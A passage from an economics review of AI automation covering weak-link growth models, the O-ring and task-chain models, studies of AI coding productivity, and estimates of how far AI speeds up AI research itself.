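They then simulate a future in which automation spreads, raises output, pays for more research and so speeds up further automation. They run it at two speeds:

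- If machines keep improving as they have in US business as a whole, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed at its present rate.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

The slow simulation depends on a fragile estimate of how many tasks firms automated each year. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to make this estimate, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, this minimum falls to 0.1 points.

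In both simulations, output depends heavily on the last few tasks. If 5% of tasks can never be automated and machines become infinitely good at the other 95%, output can rise to only 3.6 times today's level with an elasticity of 0.3. Jones therefore thinks growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

Some people who expect faster growth accept the idea of weak links but think they will disappear sooner. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the two groups' forecasts are so far apart mainly because they disagree about how seriously such bottlenecks constrain growth.

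### How long would physical work stay scarce?

If AI did all remote work, it would also do the research and engineering behind better robots, so physical work might limit output only temporarily. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example with a long delay, in which computers take over cognitive work after about 11 years and physical work after about 92. In between, workers keep roughly half of all income.

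That 80-year gap follows from assuming that computing power grows by about 22% a year and that physical work needs about ten million times as much of it as cognitive work. If computing power doubled every year instead, the gap would shrink to about 23 years. The example shows that physical work could remain scarce for decades, but the exact length is not very informative because it depends on the assumed numbers.

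*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines learn a task from data that people and machines produce by doing it. When tasks are strong complements, the ones that machines do badly are weak links that limit output at first, so the economy devotes a lot of effort to them. That effort produces data on those tasks, and machines eventually learn nearly all of them, although the last ones take a very long time. This mechanism applies better to driving, where every journey can be recorded, than to plumbing.

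Better design may also reduce how much physical work people need. A commenter on *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* argues that as people get richer, they spend more on things like medical devices, whose cost is mainly research and design, and have little use for extra houses. This is good reason to think remote work could add more than the lowest estimates suggest, though people would still have to build and staff the hospitals that use those devices.

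### What if displaced people do the physical work?

If AI did all remote work, many people would need other jobs, and the economy would need more physical work. In Barnett's formula, the ceiling on output rises in proportion to the amount of non-remote work. The table shows this ceiling with unlimited remote work as a multiple of today's output, assuming that 34% of workers do remote work today.

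| Elasticity | Nobody moves | Half of the displaced move | All of them move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 1.91 | 2.30 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

At an elasticity of 0.3, moving displaced workers can add more to output than the AI itself. Unlimited free remote work raises output by 19%, and moving half of the displaced workers raises it by another 26%. At an elasticity of 10, moving them would make almost no difference because remote work would already produce nearly all output.

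The formula is clearly too optimistic about what happens when half of them move, because it assumes that a former accountant is immediately as good at physical work as someone who has done it for years. But few people would have to leave their occupation entirely, since most occupations include some important tasks that can't be done remotely. A nurse, for example, could spend less time on records and more with patients without retraining.

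In Barnett's formula, pay for physical work changes in proportion to (Y/N)^(1/σ). If remote work rises a thousandfold and nobody switches between remote and physical work, pay for physical work rises to about 2.3 times its current level at an elasticity of 0.5, but only to about 1.8 times at an elasticity of 10. Physical workers earn less at the higher elasticity, even though the economy produces 200 times as much as at the lower one, because there is little need for their work. In that case, their share of income falls from 66% to 0.4%, and nearly all the rest goes to whoever owns the AI.

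At an elasticity of 0.5, these higher wages last even if every displaced worker moves to physical work, because output grows as fast as the number of people doing it. This is probably too optimistic, because Barnett's formula leaves out the tools and buildings those people would need. Kording and Marinescu include them in a model with separate physical and "intelligence" sectors. In their main simulation, automation first raises wages by making the economy more productive. Later, so many people move into physical work, sharing the same number of machines, that wages fall.

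Wages don't have to fall. In the two researchers' model, if the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the period of automation and then level off. The researchers also suggest investing in physical capital so that displaced workers have enough equipment to use, such as cranes for those who become builders.

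## What is AI worth when it can do all but one step of a job?

A weak link can hold back a single job as well as a whole economy. If AI drafts a contract perfectly except for one clause that makes it invalid, the contract is worthless to the client. Economists often describe such work with Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

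### When quality multiplies

In Kremer's model, we get the quality of a finished product by multiplying the qualities of its steps. If each quality lies between 0 and 1,

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

When people do all five steps of a job at quality 0.9, the quality of the result is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If AI does four of the steps perfectly and a person does the fifth at 0.9, the result rises to 0.9. If the firm instead gives the fifth step to a machine that does it at 0.5, the result falls to 0.5, which is lower than the 0.59 people achieved without AI.

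The same machine would lower the result less if the other steps were still imperfect. Giving it the fifth step lowers the result by 0.26, from 0.59 to 0.33, when the other steps are at 0.9, compared with 0.4 when they are at 1. So the better AI gets at the rest of the job, the more the last step matters. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) applies the same formula to a firm, multiplying its workers' outputs to get the firm's output, so an improvement by one worker is worth more when the others are good.

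Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. He finds it plausible that most real work is like this, which seems too strong. An office worker who handles meetings badly may still draft useful letters. In a job like that, AI that can do everything except the meetings is worth roughly the share of the work it does. The O-ring model fits best where the customer can't use part of the work.

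### Where the freed time goes

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) use this model to study automation. One worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining ones and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can put more care into strategy.

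Suppose a worker has ten hours to complete five steps. Each step's quality is 1 − 0.2/h, where h is the hours she spends on it, and the finished product's quality is the five step qualities multiplied together. If she spends two hours on each step, each has a quality of 0.9 and the product has a quality of 0.59. If machines do four of the steps perfectly, she can spend all ten hours on the fifth, which raises the quality of both that step and the product to 0.98. If she still spent only two hours on that step, the product's quality would be 0.9.

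A machine can be worth using even for a step it does worse than the worker. If a machine with a quality of 0.85 takes over one step, the worker has two and a half hours for each of the others and does them at 0.92. The overall quality is then 0.61, slightly better than before, although a comparison on that step alone would have favored the worker.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may need to automate several tasks together. Suppose a perfect product sells for $100, an imperfect one sells for proportionally less, and a perfect machine for any one step costs $7 per product. If we ignore the freed time for now, one machine raises the product's value from $59 to about $66, a gain slightly smaller than the machine's cost. A firm that tested one machine at a time would therefore buy none, even though four machines together would raise the value to $90, a gain of $31 at a cost of $28.

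Spending the time a machine frees on the remaining steps can reverse this. In the ten-hour example, the first perfect machine adds about $13 to the product's value and the fourth adds only $6, so the firm has good reason to start with one machine. Which effect is stronger depends on how soon extra time on a step stops helping.

### When does the remaining worker earn more?

If AI does four steps perfectly and could do the fifth at 0.5, a person who does the fifth at 0.9 adds $40 to each product. She added only $26 when the other steps were at 0.9. Her work becomes more valuable as AI improves at the other steps, which is why labour income can rise under partial automation. But if AI improves to 0.8 at the fifth step, her contribution falls to $10.

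The $40 is the most the firm would pay her, and her wage may be far lower. If five people used to do one step each, the four whom AI replaced may now compete for her job.

Automation's effect on wages and employment depends heavily on how many people can do the remaining work. Gans summarises research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on this point. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify for it, so wages can rise while employment falls. If technology instead takes over the most demanding part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment can rise while wages fall.

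Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) treats Gans and Goldfarb's paper as a reason to expect labour's share of income to hold up. The paper's result is weaker, because labour income can rise while labour's share falls.

Gans and Goldfarb also argue that when tasks are complements, indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to separate tasks, overstate job losses. This seems right as long as one essential step still needs a person. Once AI can do that step too, the whole job may be automated, and an index that rose by only one task would understate the change.

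### Chains of steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, look at time instead of quality. Someone who gives a step to AI has to explain what they want and check what comes back, and the time this takes is the hand-off cost. If AI does several neighbouring steps in a row, the person checks only the final result, so the whole chain needs one hand-off. (Horton and his co-authors call this cost verification, and use "hand-off" for work that passes between two people.)

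Suppose a job has five steps that take a person 10 minutes each, and every hand-off takes 6 minutes.

| Steps that AI does | Human time in minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Only the third | 46 |
| First, third and fifth | 38 |
| First, second and third | 26 |
| All but the third | 22 |
| All five | 6 |

Automating only the middle step saves 4 minutes, which is its added-one estimate. Automating the same step after the other four saves 16 minutes, which is its missing-one estimate, because it removes 10 minutes of work and also eliminates a hand-off by joining two chains into one.

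In each of two rows of the table, AI does three steps, but it saves 24 minutes when the steps are next to each other and only 12 when they are scattered.

AI also fails sometimes, and the model allows for this by having the person repeat the hand-off until the result is right. A chain succeeds only if every step in it does, so the expected time is

hand-off time / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where each q is now the chance that AI gets a step right. Suppose this is 90% for four of our steps but only 50% for the middle one. On its own, the middle step would take 12 minutes with AI, so a person should do it in 10. But once AI does the other four, automating the middle step as well cuts the expected total from about 25 minutes to 18. It would be worth doing even if AI got the middle step right only 40% of the time.

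This seems to contradict the O-ring example, in which a machine with a quality of 0.5 ruined the last step. But in the O-ring model bad work reaches the customer, while in the chain model someone notices it and tries again, so unreliable AI slows the work without lowering its quality. The chain model suits legal advice much less well than software with clear pass-or-fail tests, because a mistake in legal advice may not show up for years.

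The theory also assumes that checking the end of a chain takes the same time however long the chain is. In one of its examples, a data scientist asks AI to build an analysis and write a report on it, and checking the report takes the same effort whether or not AI also did the analysis. I find this hard to believe, because a well-written report can hide a mistake in the data. The researchers reply that chains still save time if each extra step adds less checking time than doing that step separately would take. That is true, but the extra checking reduces the savings. If each extra step in our example added 4 minutes of checking, automating the middle step last would save 8 minutes instead of 16. If each added 6 minutes, it would save only 4, the same as automating the middle step alone.

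As AI improves, the savings can also stay small for a long time and then become large. In one of the paper's examples, a job has an easy step that takes a person 8 minutes and a hard step that takes 6. An AI of quality α gets the easy step right with probability α and the hard step right with probability α¹¹. Handing off the easy step to the AI takes 4 minutes.

- Up to α = 0.5, AI isn't worth using and the job takes 14 minutes.
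- Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does only the easy step, and the time gradually falls to just over 10 minutes.
- Above 0.92, AI does both steps in one chain, and the time falls to 4 minutes as α reaches 1.

The last small improvement in AI saves more time than all the earlier ones together. Someone who measured the value of better AI at α = 0.8 would badly underestimate how much time later improvements would save.

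### Do people use AI in chains?

To test the theory, Horton and his co-authors needed to know which tasks AI could do, which ones people already use it for, and the order of the tasks. An earlier study provided people's judgements of what AI could do with O\*NET tasks, and usage records showed which tasks people bring to Anthropic's chatbot Claude. O\*NET doesn't give the order of tasks, so they used a language model to work it out. They also used a catalogue of 525 business processes, such as procurement, in which practitioners had recorded the order.

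They found that tasks people do with AI tend to be next to each other. The average run was 1.45 tasks long in the O\*NET data and 1.16 in the business processes, longer in both cases than when they shuffled the tasks at random. But both averages are close to 1, so most AI use still consists of single steps, where our example saves 4 minutes rather than 16. Some of the runs may not be chains, since the data don't show whether someone checked the work between steps.

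The researchers also compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before or after it did, a sizeable difference given that people used AI for only 13% of the O\*NET tasks. Whether AI was used two tasks away made little difference after adjustment, which suggests that the pattern isn't simply due to some occupations using AI for everything. Neighbouring tasks may still resemble each other in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

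The evidence on whether scattering reduces the use of AI is mixed. The business processes whose AI-suitable steps were more scattered used AI for a smaller share of their work, even when the number of suitable steps was the same. The researchers found no clear effect among occupations, although an earlier draft, *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (2025), had reported a substantial one.

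The researchers think the effect doesn't appear in the occupation data because a language model guessed the order of tasks. That is plausible, but the business data are also weak, because the researchers had to estimate whether people use AI for each step from the most similar O\*NET task. Only 4% of steps matched a task that showed AI use. They present all these results as associations, not as proof that chains cause people to use AI.

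### More code, but few more releases

Software development is a good place to look for a last step that delays the whole job, because developers leave a record of each stage. They save code in small batches called commits, submit sets of changes for review in pull requests, and occasionally package the result as a release that people can install.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

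| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Musolff and his co-authors think later human work, such as reviewing code and preparing releases, limits the gains. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so more code is a very poor substitute for more review. If writing code were half the cost of a release, that elasticity would limit the rise in releases to about 26%, however much code AI wrote.

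The steep fall from code to releases partly reflects what the measures count. AI may write 50 lines where a person would write 10, so 17 times as much code doesn't mean 17 times as much progress. A team that publishes a new version every month may also keep that schedule but put twice as many improvements in each version, so the number of releases would stay flat even if nothing held the team up.

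Data on app use partly answer this objection. The three economists looked at Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't, and a larger share of the apps had almost no users. If AI had made software much better, we might expect more people to use it. However, people may need more time to discover new apps, and the study covers little of the software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses.

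The developers also chose when to start using AI, and some may have started using it because they were about to begin a big project. To reduce this problem, the economists matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and checked that other coding tools didn't produce similar effects.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (changes that become part of the company's code) per engineer within a year. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

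The company reached its target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests submitted per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the earlier level. The number merged per engineer, which is the company's own measure, rose to 2.31 times its earlier level.

AI probably didn't cause all of this. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own past, and with coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months, they estimated that AI had raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods miss part of a benefit that grows with experience.

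The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But nobody measured how much the extra code was worth to customers. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, which made it an unusually good place for AI to succeed. Even there, the estimated gain was 44% in newer code and an uncertain 12% in code begun before 2022.

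Review became the bottleneck. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company responded by changing how it reviewed code.

| Share of pull requests | Before, in % | By April 2026, in % |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89 | 68 |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39 | 21 |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19 | 84 |

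If AI reviews code less well than people do, the O-ring model predicts worse software. One study found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they weren't more likely to follow AI-written code with a fix than with a new feature. These are coarse measures, and hard-to-maintain code may not cause trouble until years later.

Volunteers also seem to save time on review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, and found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review.

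The two large studies don't conflict. At the stage they both measure, Musolff and his co-authors found 2.5 times as many pull requests, and He and colleagues found about twice as many. After that stage, the GitHub study found a smaller gain of only 1.3 times as many releases, which He and colleagues didn't count. The company sells an online service, so merged changes may reach its customers without a release that GitHub records. Its experience suggests that the human effort needed at a late stage isn't fixed, because a firm can decide to check less.

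### Redesigning the job

Firms can save time by reordering a job before AI can do the missing step. In the five-step example, when a person does only the middle step, AI does the other four in two chains and the person needs 22 minutes in total. If the firm can move that step to the end, AI does the other four in one chain and the total falls to 16 minutes. The missing-one estimate for the step falls from 16 minutes to 10, although AI still can't do it. This works only if the steps can be reordered. An accountant, for example, can't discuss a finished tax return with a client before someone has prepared it.

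In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises firms to look for places where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there. This is better than automating whichever task AI does best, because speeding up a stage that isn't the bottleneck only lengthens the queue at the next one.

Firms can also divide the remaining work differently. Gans gives the example of a radiologist who reads scans and advises other doctors. If AI reads the scans, the hospital might ask her to supervise the AI as well as advise, or hire a specialist to supervise it and let her concentrate on advice. A study that assumes her job description stays the same can miss much of what happens to her pay.

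Horton and his co-authors explain why jobs include such mixtures of tasks. A university pays a professor the same rate when she wipes the board as when she lectures. A cleaner would be cheaper per minute, but finding one in the middle of a lecture would take more time than it saved. AI can reduce the skill a job requires, which makes it cheaper for one person to do many tasks. But it can also write the notes people need when they pass work to each other, which makes narrow jobs cheaper. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

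Redesign can be slow. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) studied how AT&T replaced the telephone operators who connected calls by hand. Automatic switching was at first profitable only in larger markets, and spread as the technology improved or the areas it served grew. They conclude that a single task can hold up automation if it interacts with many others.

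### Does the last tenth of a job expand?

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that once AI has automated 90% of a job, everyone will work on the remaining 10%. Gans points out that this is only one possibility. Lawyers might take on more clients and spend more time on strategy, or there might be less work for lawyers.

Demand largely determines which of these happens. Suppose AI cuts the human time per client by 90% and the price also falls by 90%. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, clients buy 10^ε times as much, and employment becomes 10^(ε − 1) times what it was. With an elasticity of 1, employment stays the same. With 0.5, the number of clients more than triples, but about two-thirds of the jobs disappear. With 1.5, employment more than triples. Better service could attract further clients, and Gans notes that after cash machines spread, bank tellers' work changed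 while demand grew.

Software gives mixed evidence. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the work expanded, with developers active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1 and the share of their activity outside normal hours rising from 7% to 11%. But the company had told them to produce more, so we can't tell what they would have done with the time otherwise. Data from the app stores suggest that demand can be a limit, since the number of new apps rose but people didn't use them more.

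The last tenth of cases may also take more than a tenth of the working time. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that a success rate on routine cases doesn't tell a firm how much labour the exceptions take. Suppose an insurer handles 100 claims, 90 that take 10 minutes each and 10 that take 50. AI that handles the 90 easy ones automates 90% of the claims but only 64% of the working time. The number of claims would then have to grow 2.8-fold, not tenfold, to keep everyone employed.

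## How much does automating code speed up AI research?

At the leading AI companies, models now write most of the code, while chips, data and good research judgement remain scarce. If writing code was the main bottleneck in AI research, the research should now be many times faster than it was two years ago.

### Amdahl's law

Engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a whole process gets when only part of it speeds up. If a fraction f of the original time goes to a part that becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

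1/((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 40 of coding, 40 of waiting for experiments and 20 of deciding what to try and what the results mean.

| What becomes instant | Days left | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 1.67 times |
| Judgement | 80 | 1.25 times |
| Coding and judgement | 40 | 2.5 times |

Automating both coding and judgement speeds up the project by a factor of 2.5, which is more than the product of the separate speedups (1.67 × 1.25 = 2.08). The days saved add up (40 + 20 = 60). But the 20 days of judgement are a fifth of the original project and a third of what remains once coding is instant, so removing them raises the speed more after coding is automated.

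Each further increase in coding speed also helps less. AI that makes coding four times as fast makes the whole project 1.43 times as fast, and instant coding would raise this only to 1.67 times.

The law assumes that speeding up one part doesn't change how long the others take, which isn't quite true of research. Better code can make experiments run faster. If instant coding also halved the waiting time, the project would take 40 days, the same as if coding and judgement were both instant but the waiting time hadn't changed.

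Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs don't speed up this much.

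Code that people have already optimised is a harder test. METR gave six models up to $10,000 to improve NanoGPT, a public project whose contributors had, in 82 steps, made a small model train 33 times as fast. METR very roughly estimated that people need 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each further 1% improvement, so they would get about 4% for $10,000. According to The Decoder, agents had made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to apple-picking robots, because they have mostly made the easiest improvements.

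### What the companies say about themselves

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company measured this itself, and the share depends on which code it counts. Its leaders have said 90% or more when including scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted an earlier claim of 90%. In January 2026, one Anthropic engineer said AI wrote all his code, while a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide figure was 70% to 90%.

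The share of code Claude writes doesn't tell us how much time it saves. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day as before and Claude adds 400, Claude has written 80% of the code and saved her no time. Anthropic's numbers are consistent with something like this. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% was 1.6 times the engineer's total output in 2024. Some of that 20% came from other software or from Claude without being recorded as Claude's, so people surely wrote less than that, but we can't infer from the 80% how much less.

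Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gained the fixes but didn't save four years of work, because it would never have assigned anyone to the job.

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an outside group, estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. These figures measure different things in different months, but they get smaller in the same way as the figures for ordinary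 software developers, who wrote far more code but published only a few more releases.

The company's newest measure is an index of how far Claude has automated the company's research and development, on an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, and none of it is fully autonomous.

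Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from its July 2026 work records, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One Claude model examined how staff carried out each task, and another rated how automated it was. Claude could easily overrate its own contribution, but that wouldn't explain such a steep rise if it rated every month in the same way.

Even if the 26% is right, we can't work out from it alone how much faster research goes. Research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast if the 26% were a share of working time, that work took people no time to supervise, and the rest went as slowly as before. But supervision takes time, and Claude also helps with most of the rest.

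In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that it fell short of the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration due to AI. Some staff say they produce four times as much, and Amdahl's law explains how this and Anthropic's conclusion can both be true. If people did their own work four times as fast on a project that used to take 100 days, but still spent 40 days waiting for experiments, the whole project would go only 1.8 times as fast.

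METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of an Anthropic report on earlier models, also criticises this kind of assessment. It says that staff surveys are hard to calibrate and that research could speed up substantially long before AI can replace researchers.

### Research without the researchers' judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents that also had to make the decisions. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data have changed, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and extra computing power for experiments. The goal was to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the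 original authors graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other tried six approaches in 14 hours, gave up on all of them, and wrote a paper arguing that what it had been asked to build couldn't work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the authors, and the agents responded mostly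 by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although this agent used its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that AI had written them, and they had their own ideas about the right answer. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These limitations don't make the rejections look unfair, but a few more papers or a stronger model could change the result. The team couldn't test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited what it would do in frontier AI research.

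Amdahl's law assumes that someone still does the slow part well. A researcher who makes the decisions and leaves the coding to an agent could finish our example project 1.67 times as fast. The agents in this experiment worked without such a researcher, and although they did the engineering quickly, they produced nothing the authors would accept. The experiment is good evidence about removing people altogether, but it doesn't measure how much agents speed up the people they work for.

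Agents do much better when someone else defines success. Anthropic had agents work on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress at the frontier depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving a known score. If it depends mostly on improving a known score, the companies rarely need the open-ended work that their agents failed at.

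### Erdil's case for slow progress

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives three reasons why AI that is good at coding may not speed up AI research much.

Erdil's first argument is that a researcher's job is messy, like most office jobs, so AI won't be able to do it much sooner than it can do remote work in general. This argument has held up only in part. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dealt well with crashing machines and missing files, the sort of mess that seemed likely to stop them. But they failed at judgement, which the argument also covers.

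He also thinks computing power and data limit research as much as thinking does. Even if AI made both coding and judgement instant, our example project would still take 40 days because of the wait for experiments. To be ten times as fast, it would have to finish in 10 days, so the experiments would need to take a quarter of the time.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. Experiments may not need that much computing, because researchers with more time to think might design smaller experiments or choose better ones. The only attempt the paper cites to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive.

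Finally, Erdil argues that many new algorithms help only in very large training runs. If so, a company with brilliant AI researchers and a fixed number of chips would soon run out of improvements it could use. Cunningham and colleagues consider it settled that progress has favoured large runs. One study they cite found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. But they point out that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If chips became scarce, researchers might find methods that suit smaller runs.

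Erdil himself says these arguments "are not very strong". In April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months without much growth in computing power.

His median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work rests on other evidence. He put the pay for such work worldwide at about $20 trillion a year. The revenue of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, would match that in seven to eight years if it kept growing at the same rate, but he expected its growth to slow, as that of internet companies did after 2000. Revenue is an odd measure of automation, since AI that does a job for a tenth of the wage earns only a tenth as much. He also calculated that $10 trillion a year could, in 20 years, buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. That comparison matters only if AI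 needs about as much computing as a brain to do the same work, which he admits nobody knows.

### The case for fast acceleration

Kokotajlo and others who expect fast progress think AI will be superhuman at coding and research well before it can do most office jobs. It would then improve its own software, and each better model would do the work of a larger and more able research staff. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two, the leading companies' effective workforces will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI agents.

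In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. If each were as productive as a human researcher, we would expect the company's progress to have far more than doubled. So either an agent is much less productive than a researcher, or 30,000 researchers would also have spent most of their time waiting for computing time.

Anthropic mainly argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. It adds that even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, people could spend all their time choosing them and leave the rest to Claude. This supports a large gain, but not the "compounding acceleration" Anthropic infers. If choosing directions takes 5% of the work and people can't do it any faster, research can become at most 20 times as fast,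 however good Claude becomes at the other 95%.

The acceleration could compound if Claude's judgement also kept improving. To measure that judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement seems to be improving, but the 64% figure is mostly evidence that it can help people who are about to make a mistake.

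OpenAI's evidence is mainly about how much it uses AI. It reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. According to a chart described by Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher used about $150 of AI a day in June and about $600 a day by late August, which would come to $150,000 a year over 250 working days. The company presumably wouldn't divert that much computing power from other uses without some benefit, but these figures don't measure how much faster the research goes.

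OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page technical report on the models doesn't mention this help.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no increase in people or computing power. They measure a model's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if

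r × u × c > 1,

where

- r is the percentage by which algorithms improve for each 1% increase in research effort. They estimate this at 1, because both have roughly tripled every year.
- u is the proportional rise in research effort when the best model gains one ECI point.
- c is the number of points a model gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). They estimate this at 6.5.

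So u has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. One extra point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. If that point also makes research 15% more productive, the gain is enough to produce the next point. If it raises productivity by less, each round adds less than the one before and the acceleration fades.

Nobody has measured u directly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If staff now produce four times as much, their output has risen by about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, but is probably getting stronger.

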